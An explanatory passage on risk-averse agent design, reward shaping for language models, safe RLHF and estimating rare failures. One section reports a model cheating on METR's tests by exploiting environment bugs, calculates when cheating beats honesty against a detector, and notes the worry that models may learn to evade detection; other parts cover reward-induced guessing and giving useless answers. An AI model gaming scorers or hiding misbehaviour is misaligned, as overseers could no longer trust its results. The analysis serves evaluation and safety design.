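CVaR creates a further problem for an agent that learns by trial and error. In policy gradient, a common method, the agent plays many episodes and then changes its policy to make actions from successful episodes more likely. The obvious way to reduce tail losses is to train only on the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%, but this discards the rest.

Ido Greenberg and colleagues showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that training an agent on only its worst episodes can stop it from discovering good policies. Suppose that 5 out of 100 episodes in a maze happen to follow a long, safe route to the exit and the others fail. An agent trained on only the 10 worst episodes sees none of those successes. It learns which failures were worse than others, but not that the safe route exists, and it may end up standing still.

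The method starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows the selection to the worst ones. It also generates difficult conditions more often than they would normally occur, so that the agent sees enough of them. It handled bad cases better than standard methods on a maze, a driving task and a task of allocating computing resources, including in some tests where ordinary CVaR training failed completely.

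Harry Mead and colleagues propose a simpler change in *Return Capping* (2025). They keep every episode but cap its score. This follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. If R is the total reward and c the cap, minimising the average shortfall below c is the same as maximising the average of min(R, c). A success in the maze then counts up to the cap instead of being ignored, so the agent can learn from it. Mead and colleagues show that the capped problem has the same solution as the original one if the cap equals the VaR of the best policy, and they report better results than methods that discard episodes. The agent doesn't know this VaR at the start and has to estimate it as it learns.

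### Exponential utility

A designer can also make an agent avoid bad tails by giving bad outcomes lower utilities and averaging as usual. This is harder when a plan has many steps, as Koenig and Simmons (1993) explain in *Utility-Based Planning*. The planner cannot simply replace the cost of each step with its utility, because the utility of a total cost is not usually the sum of the utilities of its parts.

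In their example, an agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.48 and a coin toss between 0.10 and 1.00. Its utility is minus the square root of its total cost. If it has already spent 0.10, it prefers the coin toss, and if it has already spent 1.00, it prefers the certain cost. So a planner would again have to include the cost so far in the state.

Exponential utility avoids this problem. For a cost Z and a positive number λ, the agent minimises the average of e^(λZ). Costs already incurred multiply the harm of every option by the same factor, so they don't change the ranking. Taking a logarithm turns the average back into minutes:

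(1/λ) × log E[e^(λZ)]

This number, sometimes called the entropic risk, is the certain journey time that the agent considers as bad as the uncertain trip. For the commuter:

| λ per minute | Car | Train, always waiting | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 33 | 37.3 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 34.0 | 37.3 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 39.9 | 37.4 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 49.3 | 37.4 | 45 |

The employee switches from the car to the train when λ reaches about 0.035, where the harm doubles with every 20 minutes. An employee with a given λ makes the same choice at the junction as they planned at home. Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer proved in 2009 that, under some technical conditions, the entropic measure is the only one that satisfies translation invariance, depends only on the distribution of losses and remains consistent over time. The mean and the worst case are its two extremes. A designer who wants CVaR's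 axioms therefore has to give up either consistency over time or a measure that depends only on the distribution of the total loss.

Extreme caution can stop an agent from telling good plans from bad ones. If λ is above about 0.77, each further delay of the train is ten times less likely but more than ten times as harmful, so the average harm of always waiting is infinite. Koenig and Simmons found the same problem with a block-stacking robot that sometimes drops blocks. A very risk-averse agent rates a plan that is certain to succeed eventually as badly as one that never succeeds, and it cannot recognise that a gripper that drops fewer blocks is better.

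The exponential also makes the result depend heavily on guesses about extreme events. If there is an added one-in-a-million chance that the driver gets stranded for eight hours, the car's value at λ = 0.05 rises from 39.9 minutes to about 204, while its CVaR over the worst tenth rises by less than half a second. An agent with exponential utility could therefore decide against driving because of a probability that nobody can measure.

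An exponential utility can also favour risk, which makes sense if only an exceptional result is worth anything. Koenig and Simmons give the example of a robot in a competition where only first place matters, when the robot is at best slightly faster than its rivals and may be slower. In their test, a robot must rearrange and colour some blocks. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works, while moving a block takes one minute but succeeds only one time in ten. One plan always takes 6 minutes. Another takes 21 minutes on average but only 3 if the robot is lucky. Risk-neutral and risk-averse robots choose the first plan, and sufficiently risk-seeking ones choose the second.

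An agent whose utility shrinks by a fixed factor with each minute a plan takes is equivalent to one that maximises the probability of reaching the goal in a slightly different world. If each minute halves the utility, that world adds a 50% chance per minute of ending up in a dead end. The agent would therefore choose a one-minute plan that works half the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) over a three-minute plan that always works (0.5³ = 0.125). Discounting a goal by a fixed factor per step has the same effect, so a designer who does it for convenience makes the agent willing to accept a lower chance of success to save time.

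### Values or attitude to risk

Whether aversion to bad tails belongs in the utilities is a matter of dispute. According to expected utility theory, it does. Someone who prefers a certain million dollars to a fair coin toss for two million must value the second million less than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that this leaves something out. A person might value both millions equally and still care more about what happens if things go badly. Buchak therefore adds a function r for the person's attitude to risk. With the outcomes ordered from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

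u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(at least x₃)) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The person starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its value.

This fits the answers in Allais's problem that utilities alone could not fit. Suppose winning nothing is worth 0, one million is worth 1 and five million is worth 2, with r(p) = p². The certain million is worth 1 and the alternative gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990, so the person takes the certain million. In the other choice, a 0.11 chance of one million is worth 0.0121 and a 0.10 chance of five million is worth 0.02, so they take the chance of five million.

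CVaR has the same form, with utility equal to money and an r that gives no weight to improvements outside the tail. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe strong connections like this one between risk measures and the theory of preferences.

Buchak's theory violates the independence axiom. Under this axiom, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of B. The employee who minimises CVaR violates it at the junction. They prefer the highway to the side road in heavy traffic, but when heavy traffic is only a one in ten possibility and the other mornings are the same under both plans, they prefer the plan with the side road.

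An employee who knows that they will change their mind faces a CVaR of 71 minutes, compared with 60 if they could commit to the side road. They would therefore accept up to 11 extra minutes on every trip for a device that forces the car to take the side road. They might also refuse to listen to a free traffic report that would make them reconsider. An expected-utility maximiser with fixed preferences never has a reason to do either.

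Defenders of Buchak can reply that the employee should make a plan and keep to it. This is hard for people but easy for a machine with a stored policy. It is harder for one that recalculates its plan during the trip, as many robots do, because the program has to store the allowance c from the start. If somebody restarts the robot at the junction and it loses its record of how the trip began, it will choose the highway.

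The dispute also matters less when an agent repeats a decision many times. An employee who drives 250 times a year, with independent traffic each day, averages about 34.5 minutes per trip even over the worst tenth of years, compared with the train's 37.3, although the train has a much better CVaR on any single morning. If only the total time matters, the designer should measure the tail of the whole year, and the employee should drive. The designer should measure the tail of each morning instead if a late arrival does damage that a quick trip the next day can't repair.

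Koenig and Simmons make the same point with an agent that gets its food each month from a lottery. Over many years, the amount of food will be close to the average. But the food spoils within 30 days, so a good month cannot make up for a bad one.

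## Setting rewards for agents that learn

In most of the examples so far, a program calculates a policy from a model and a criterion. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and the designer's values influence them only through the rewards they get in training.

The simplest reward is 1 if a scorer accepts the result and 0 if it does not. As with utilities of 1 and 0, the average reward is then the probability of success, where success means acceptance by the scorer. If actions carry no penalty and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, training pushes the agent towards the policy whose results the scorer is most likely to accept. The agent becomes a probability-maximiser. Haddawy and Hanks showed that maximising the probability of success is right in general only if all successes are equally good and all failures equally bad.

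*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other as standard for language models that learn to reason before answering. The scorer is usually a simple program. In one of the paper's experiments, it accepts only answers that match the reference answer character for character, so a correct answer worded differently gets 0. A coding agent that gets 1 when its program passes some tests gets no extra reward for writing readable code, saving computing time or leaving unrelated files alone, unless the tests check for these things.

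### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Scoring that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else encourages such guesses, because even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point that "I don't know" can't earn. Under this scoring, admitting ignorance is never the best response as long as some answer has any chance of being right.

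Developers compare their models on public tests, so how those tests are scored matters even if nobody uses them in training. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that never guesses would rank below an otherwise identical model that always does.

Scoring is only part of the explanation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper published in *Nature*, shows that learning to predict the next word already leads to errors about facts that rarely appear in the training text, even if that text contains no mistakes.

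Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer score 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −m. If the model is right with probability q, answering scores on average

q − m × (1 − q)

This is above 0 if q > m / (1 + m). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer sets m / (1 + m) = t, which gives

m = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence:

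| Threshold t | Penalty | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

A designer who chooses t = 0.9 has decided that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right answer is good. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does in use, but that this harm varies too much between applications and users for that to be practical. They suggest instead stating a threshold in the instructions for each question, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. As they acknowledge, their scheme also treats all errors alike, so a wrong birthday loses the same 9 points as a wrong dose of medicine.

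### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions had little effect on the models they tested. They gave 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Under the highest penalty, a model that always answers and is right 90% of the time scores an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, so it would score higher by saying "I don't know" to everything.

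The penalty works better as part of the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on competition mathematics with different penalties. In this table, the last two columns are calculated from the others and show the average score per question if a wrong answer costs 1 or 10 points in use:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
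|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

With a penalty of 1, the model gives up one right answer and avoids five wrong ones per hundred questions, which looks worthwhile for almost any use. With a penalty of 10, it gives up a quarter of its right answers, which is worthwhile only where errors do serious harm.

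Too high a penalty can stop a model from learning. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up never answering. That penalty sets the threshold for answering at 20/21, or about 95%, which a model that is still learning rarely reaches. Once the model declines every question, its reward is always 0, so training can no longer use the rewards to distinguish better answers from worse ones. A model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but later recovered and declined only 10%.

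Each of these models has a single, fixed tolerance for errors. A hospital and a quiz site would need different models, or one model that adjusts to a threshold stated by the user. In an earlier attempt at the second option, the model behaved the same whatever threshold it was given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a detail of GRPO, the training method. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question, then strengthens or weakens each answer according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

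Suppose that 6 of 8 answers are right and 2 are wrong:

| Threshold | Rewards | Distance from the average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.58 and −1.73 |
| 0.9 | 1 and −9 | 2.5 and −7.5 | 0.58 and −1.73 |

The division removes the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9. Some of the difference remains only in the rare groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals. So He and colleagues leave out the division. To keep the largest penalties from dominating the training, they also gradually scale down all rewards for high thresholds. This scaling doesn't affect whether answering or refusing has the higher expected reward.

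When the user raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their model leaves unanswered rises from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and the share of its answers that are right rises from about 68% to 81%. When it has to answer every question, it is right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model with the ordinary reward.

But 81% is still below the 90% the user asked for. The shortfall is largest on a test of obscure facts, where accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the requested level. The penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the agent is confident, but its confident answers can still be wrong.

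### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of declining to answer, a model can give its best answer and state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues reward both. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to judge forecasts. Suppose the model's answer is right with probability 0.8. Stating a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.64 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.60 and stating 0.5 earns 0.55. In general, a model that is right with probability p does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

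This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose somebody draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 after the model has answered. If q is above t, the answer scores 1 − t if right and −t if wrong. Otherwise it scores 0. Twice the average of this score over t is exactly the reward of Damani and colleagues, as He and colleagues prove. The reward therefore suits a designer who doesn't know which threshold the users will want.

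Damani and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, their reward reduced the average gap from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%.

The results are weaker on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The gap for the model trained on paragraphs was still 0.21, though this was better than the 0.46 with the ordinary reward. A variant of the mathematics model that first studied examples of reasoning about uncertainty stated its confidence more accurately, but it answered only 43.8% of the unfamiliar questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for the model with the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training made it forget other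 skills.

A small change to the formula can do much more damage. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tried doubling the squared term. With accurately stated confidence, the average reward is then

p − 2 × p × (1 − p) = p × (2p − 1)

which is negative if p is below 0.5. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns exactly 0. On hard questions, therefore, the model does better by giving a useless answer than by trying. The table shows the share of right answers on one dataset:

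| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With the squared term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With the squared term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled term reduced accuracy to almost zero, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On an easier set it did hardly any harm, so a designer who had tested only on that set would have missed the problem.

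Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this incentive. In essence, the best achievable reward must rise with the probability of being right. *CalibraRL* (2026) takes a related precaution and gives every wrong answer a reward of at most −1, however low the confidence. But training can go badly even with a sound incentive. One reward that meets Tan and colleagues' condition still reduced accuracy on the easier of the difficult mathematics problems from 53% to 33%.

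### Winning by half a point

A pass-or-fail reward is also the same for every success. In the board game Go, a player can win by half a point or by fifty, but programs that learned by playing against themselves mostly got the same reward for both. This is fine in a tournament, but it gives a program that is far ahead no reason to avoid giving points away, and one that is behind no reason to keep the loss small. Such a program is a poor teacher, because a student who asks about a move that loses ten points may learn only that the game is still won.

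KataGo, a Go program from 2019, gets some extra reward for the margin. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the 2019 paper that introduced KataGo, explains that this was meant to make it more useful for analysing human games and for games in which the weaker player gets a head start. If x is the final difference in points, the program maximises the average of

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

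The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, c sets how much the margin matters, x₀ is the score on which the curve is centred, and b is the width of the board. With c = 0.5, x₀ = 0 and a board 19 lines wide, a win by half a point is worth about 1.01, a win by 20 points about 1.26 and a win by 100 points about 1.44. The curve flattens at large margins so that the program doesn't pursue enormous but unlikely wins.

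With these settings, every win is still worth more than every loss, but the program may risk a win to improve the margin. Suppose it can win by half a point for certain, or play a move that wins by 20 points with probability 1 − ε and otherwise loses by half a point. The move is better if

(1 − ε) × 1.258 − ε × 1.008 > 1.008

which holds for ε below about 0.11. So the program would accept up to an 11% chance of losing. For a teacher this may be reasonable, but in the last round of a tournament it would be a mistake. (In its main training run, KataGo used a slightly lower c of 0.4 after the first two days.)

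KataGo became very strong despite the extra term. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) calls KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program of its time, but attributes much of its efficiency to other improvements.

### One success or every success

An agent that works on a task several times may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. *τ-bench* (2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, distinguishes two ways of scoring this. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The measure that *τ-bench* introduces, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, these are

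pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 8, the first is 0.99999999 and the second is 0.43.

Which one a designer should use depends on what happens to the failures. If a programmer can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, pass@8 is appropriate. An airline whose agent handles eight customers with the same request needs all eight attempts to succeed. Choosing the wrong measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on every task, and another always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest:

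| | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always on half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real agents lie between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, and on all eight attempts at a task 25% of the time. If every task had been equally difficult for it, it would have succeeded on all eight only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). So some tasks were reliably easy for it.

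Much stronger agents still show a large gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate across all 20 attempts, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came second with 46.9%, although it was fifth on single attempts with 58.3%, so its successes must be concentrated on tasks that it nearly always completes. The figures in the last column are slightly too high because they are estimates that give partial credit to tasks with one or two failures. GPT-5.2 actually completed 44 tasks, or 8.7%, on all 20 attempts.

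More attempts help only if the failures vary. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work. In one category, 11 of 13 agents did not complete any task on all three attempts, and the same failures recurred.

Neither pass@8 nor pass^8 accounts for the harm that failures do. An agent that deletes a customer's records on seven attempts and completes the task on the eighth gets a perfect score under pass@8. It fails under pass^8, but so does an agent that completes the task seven times and gives up once without causing harm.

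### When the scorer accepts cheating

A scorer can also accept a result that the designer would reject. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this when it measured the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its measure is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

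| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. The first and last describe the same behaviour but differ by a factor of more than 20 because of one decision about what counts as success.

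If the scorer accepts cheating during training, the agent learns to cheat whenever cheating is more likely to work than honesty. Giving 0 for detected cheating may not prevent this, because an honest failure also gets 0. Suppose success earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and cheating always works but the scorer detects it with probability 0.7. Cheating earns 0.3 on average, compared with 0.2 for honesty. With a penalty of m for detected cheating, it earns 0.3 − 0.7 × m, so honesty is better if m is above about 0.14. If the scorer detects only one case in ten, m has to be above 7.

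Such a penalty also rewards any way of cheating that the scorer is less likely to detect. METR raises a related concern about future models. If they misbehave much less often in tests, they could have become more trustworthy, or they could have learned to avoid detection. METR therefore finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see.

### Limits on harm in language models

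For many requests to a language model, no program can check whether a response is good. In these cases, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The reward is a single number in which helpfulness can offset harm, as in any sum of benefits and harms.

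*Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two with a constrained Markov decision process. People judge which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. One model learns a reward r from the first set of judgements and another learns a cost c from the second. The language model then learns to

maximise the average of r, subject to average c ≤ d

where d is the limit. In practice, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) explains, the program maximises the average of r − λ × (c − d) and adjusts the weight λ during training. This is again a search for the penalty at which the policy just meets its limit.

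A limit on the average cost has the weakness described in the last section. Suppose that a positive cost means a response is harmful, and that the limit is 0. If 95 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other five have a cost of 15, the average is −0.2, so the model meets the limit even though one response in twenty is harmful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that it would be better to keep every response below the limit, but that this is hard to achieve with neural networks.

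Researchers have proposed several stricter versions:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, a 2025 paper, replaces the simple limit with one that has to hold with high statistical confidence.
- *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier work that maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of the reward, which here is the average over the worst fraction α of responses.
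- *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. For every level z, the new model's probability of a cost above z should be no higher than the reference model's.

Comparing whole distributions is the most demanding of these. If the reference model exceeds a cost of 5 in 1% of responses and a cost of 10 in 0.1%, a new model that exceeds them in 0.5% and 0.2% fails, because it exceeds 10 more often. A model that passes is no worse than the reference on average or in any part of the tail. But the standard is relative, as with the quantilizer, so it is weak if the reference model is dangerous.

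All these methods depend on a learned cost model, which can be wrong, and the evidence for them often depends on such a model too. The study of high-confidence constraints plots the helpfulness and harmfulness of responses as judged by its own trained models, and a response counts as harmful if the cost model scores it above 0. Such a plot can show that training reduced the predicted cost, but separate human judgements are needed to show that the responses did less harm.

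Training can also make the cost model's errors more frequent. Suppose the cost model detects 95% of harmful responses. If the other 5% earn high rewards for helpfulness, the language model learns to produce those, since the objective does not penalise them. A stricter limit does not help, because their predicted cost is low.

Even a cost model that predicts human judgements perfectly may misjudge severity. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the cost model learns from comparisons, together with labels for safe and unsafe responses. The usual assumption is that people judge response A more harmful than response B with probability

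1 / (1 + e^(−(c(A) − c(B))))

The difference in cost between two responses reflects how reliably people agree on which is worse, not how much worse it is. Suppose 99% of people judge an insult more harmful than a polite reply, and 99% judge instructions for making a weapon more harmful than the insult. Each difference in cost is then log(99), or about 4.6. The instructions are 9.2 above the polite reply and the insult is 4.6 above it, so on this scale the instructions are only twice as bad as the insult.

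The labels for safe and unsafe responses set the point on this scale where harm begins, but they don't correct the distances between responses. An average or a CVaR of these costs will therefore give the worst responses far too little weight. To correct this, the designer would have to ask people a different question, such as how many insults they would accept to prevent one set of instructions for a weapon.

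## Estimating and testing for rare disasters

Someone has to estimate how likely disasters are, whether the designer judges a policy by its average, its tail or its worst case within an ambiguity set. The simplest way is to run the agent many times and count the disasters, but this works badly if they are rare.

### How little a clean record shows

Suppose a delivery robot has made n independent trips without an accident. If each trip has an accident with probability p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

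p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, a clean record of this length would happen less than one time in twenty, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound. After 1,000 trips without an accident the bound is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 accidents in a million trips. If there has been one accident in n trips, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The bound 3/n falls to this rate after 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence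 about deaths and injuries.

Even a good car could easily fail this test. A car as safe as a human driver would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The chance would be 22% for a car with half the human death rate, and 74% for one with a tenth of it.

Driverless taxis have since built up a longer record. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which operates such taxis, published a comparison with human drivers. They found that over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January of that year, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. This is encouraging, although the company was assessing its own cars. But the distance was too short to compare deaths alone. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, about five times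 the human rate.

The rule also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Strictly, a car that gets new software has to start again from zero, and so does a fleet that moves from sunny suburbs to snowy mountains.

### Making failures happen more often

In a simulator, a designer can make failures more frequent and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling.

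Suppose a robot hits a pedestrian if its camera misses them in six consecutive frames, and the camera misses them in each frame independently with probability 0.05. The probability of a collision is 0.05⁶, or about 1.6 in 100 million, so an ordinary simulation would need 64 million runs on average to produce one.

Now let the simulated camera miss the pedestrian half the time:

1. Each run ends in a collision with probability 0.5⁶ = 1/64, so 10,000 runs produce about 156 collisions.
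2. Each collision was more likely in the simulation than in reality, by a factor of (0.5/0.05)⁶, or one million. So it counts as only a millionth of a collision.
3. The estimate is 156/10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1.56 × 10⁻⁸, which is the right answer.

This estimate has a random error of about 8%. An ordinary simulation would need about ten billion runs to reach the same accuracy.

In this example the designer can multiply six numbers instead, but in a realistic simulator the pedestrian moves, the light changes and no such formula exists. The designer then has to guess which events to make more frequent, and a bad guess can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose the robot's brakes also fail on one trip in a million. If the designer biases only the camera, 10,000 runs will probably include no brake failure. The estimate will stay near 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, although the true probability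 of a collision is 65 times higher.

Adaptive stress testing can help find such an overlooked cause. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) treats the search for a failure as a Markov decision process in which a learning program controls the robot's environment rather than the robot. The program chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors and other people's movements. It gets a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Otherwise, its reward is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the events it chose. Maximising this sum also maximises the product of the probabilities, so the program looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It resembles the adversary in a worst-case calculation, except that it is penalised for choosing improbable events.

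With logarithms to base 10, six missed frames score about −7.8 and a brake failure scores −6, so a successful search would report the brake failure.

The result is a scenario for engineers to study, and its probability can be far below the total probability of failure. If the robot could also fail in a thousand other ways, each with probability 10⁻⁸, together they would be ten times as likely as the brake failure. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because it may have covered the wrong scenarios.

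### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Another approach is to measure how close ordinary cases come to failure and extrapolate from the closest ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before release, and the model may then receive billions. If none of the thousand produces a harmful answer, the 3/n bound implies that the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean millions of harmful answers after release.

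A model's answers are partly random, so a query that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on another attempt. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Measuring it for each query gives much more information than recording one harmless answer.

They then look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple pattern for many distributions. If Q(n) is the level that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

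−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit these to the ten highest values in the test set. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.001. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, so the formula multiplies it by 3/4 at each further step:

| One query in | Elicitation probability above | |
|---|---|---|
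| 100 | 10⁻⁴ = 0.0001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ = 0.001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·²⁵ ≈ 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ ≈ 0.02 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹·²⁷ ≈ 0.05 | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second value had been 0.0006 instead of 0.001, the last forecast would be about 0.02.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old.

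Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these two figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they might lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

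Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. But a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 complete answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

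A model can be unsafe even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt after each refusal, or users who find new applications. They also forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. They expect the method to extend to much larger numbers of queries, but a forecast from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and nobody can check it before release.

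### When the calculation is the weak point

A calculated probability may be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's figure is really the probability of disaster given that the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

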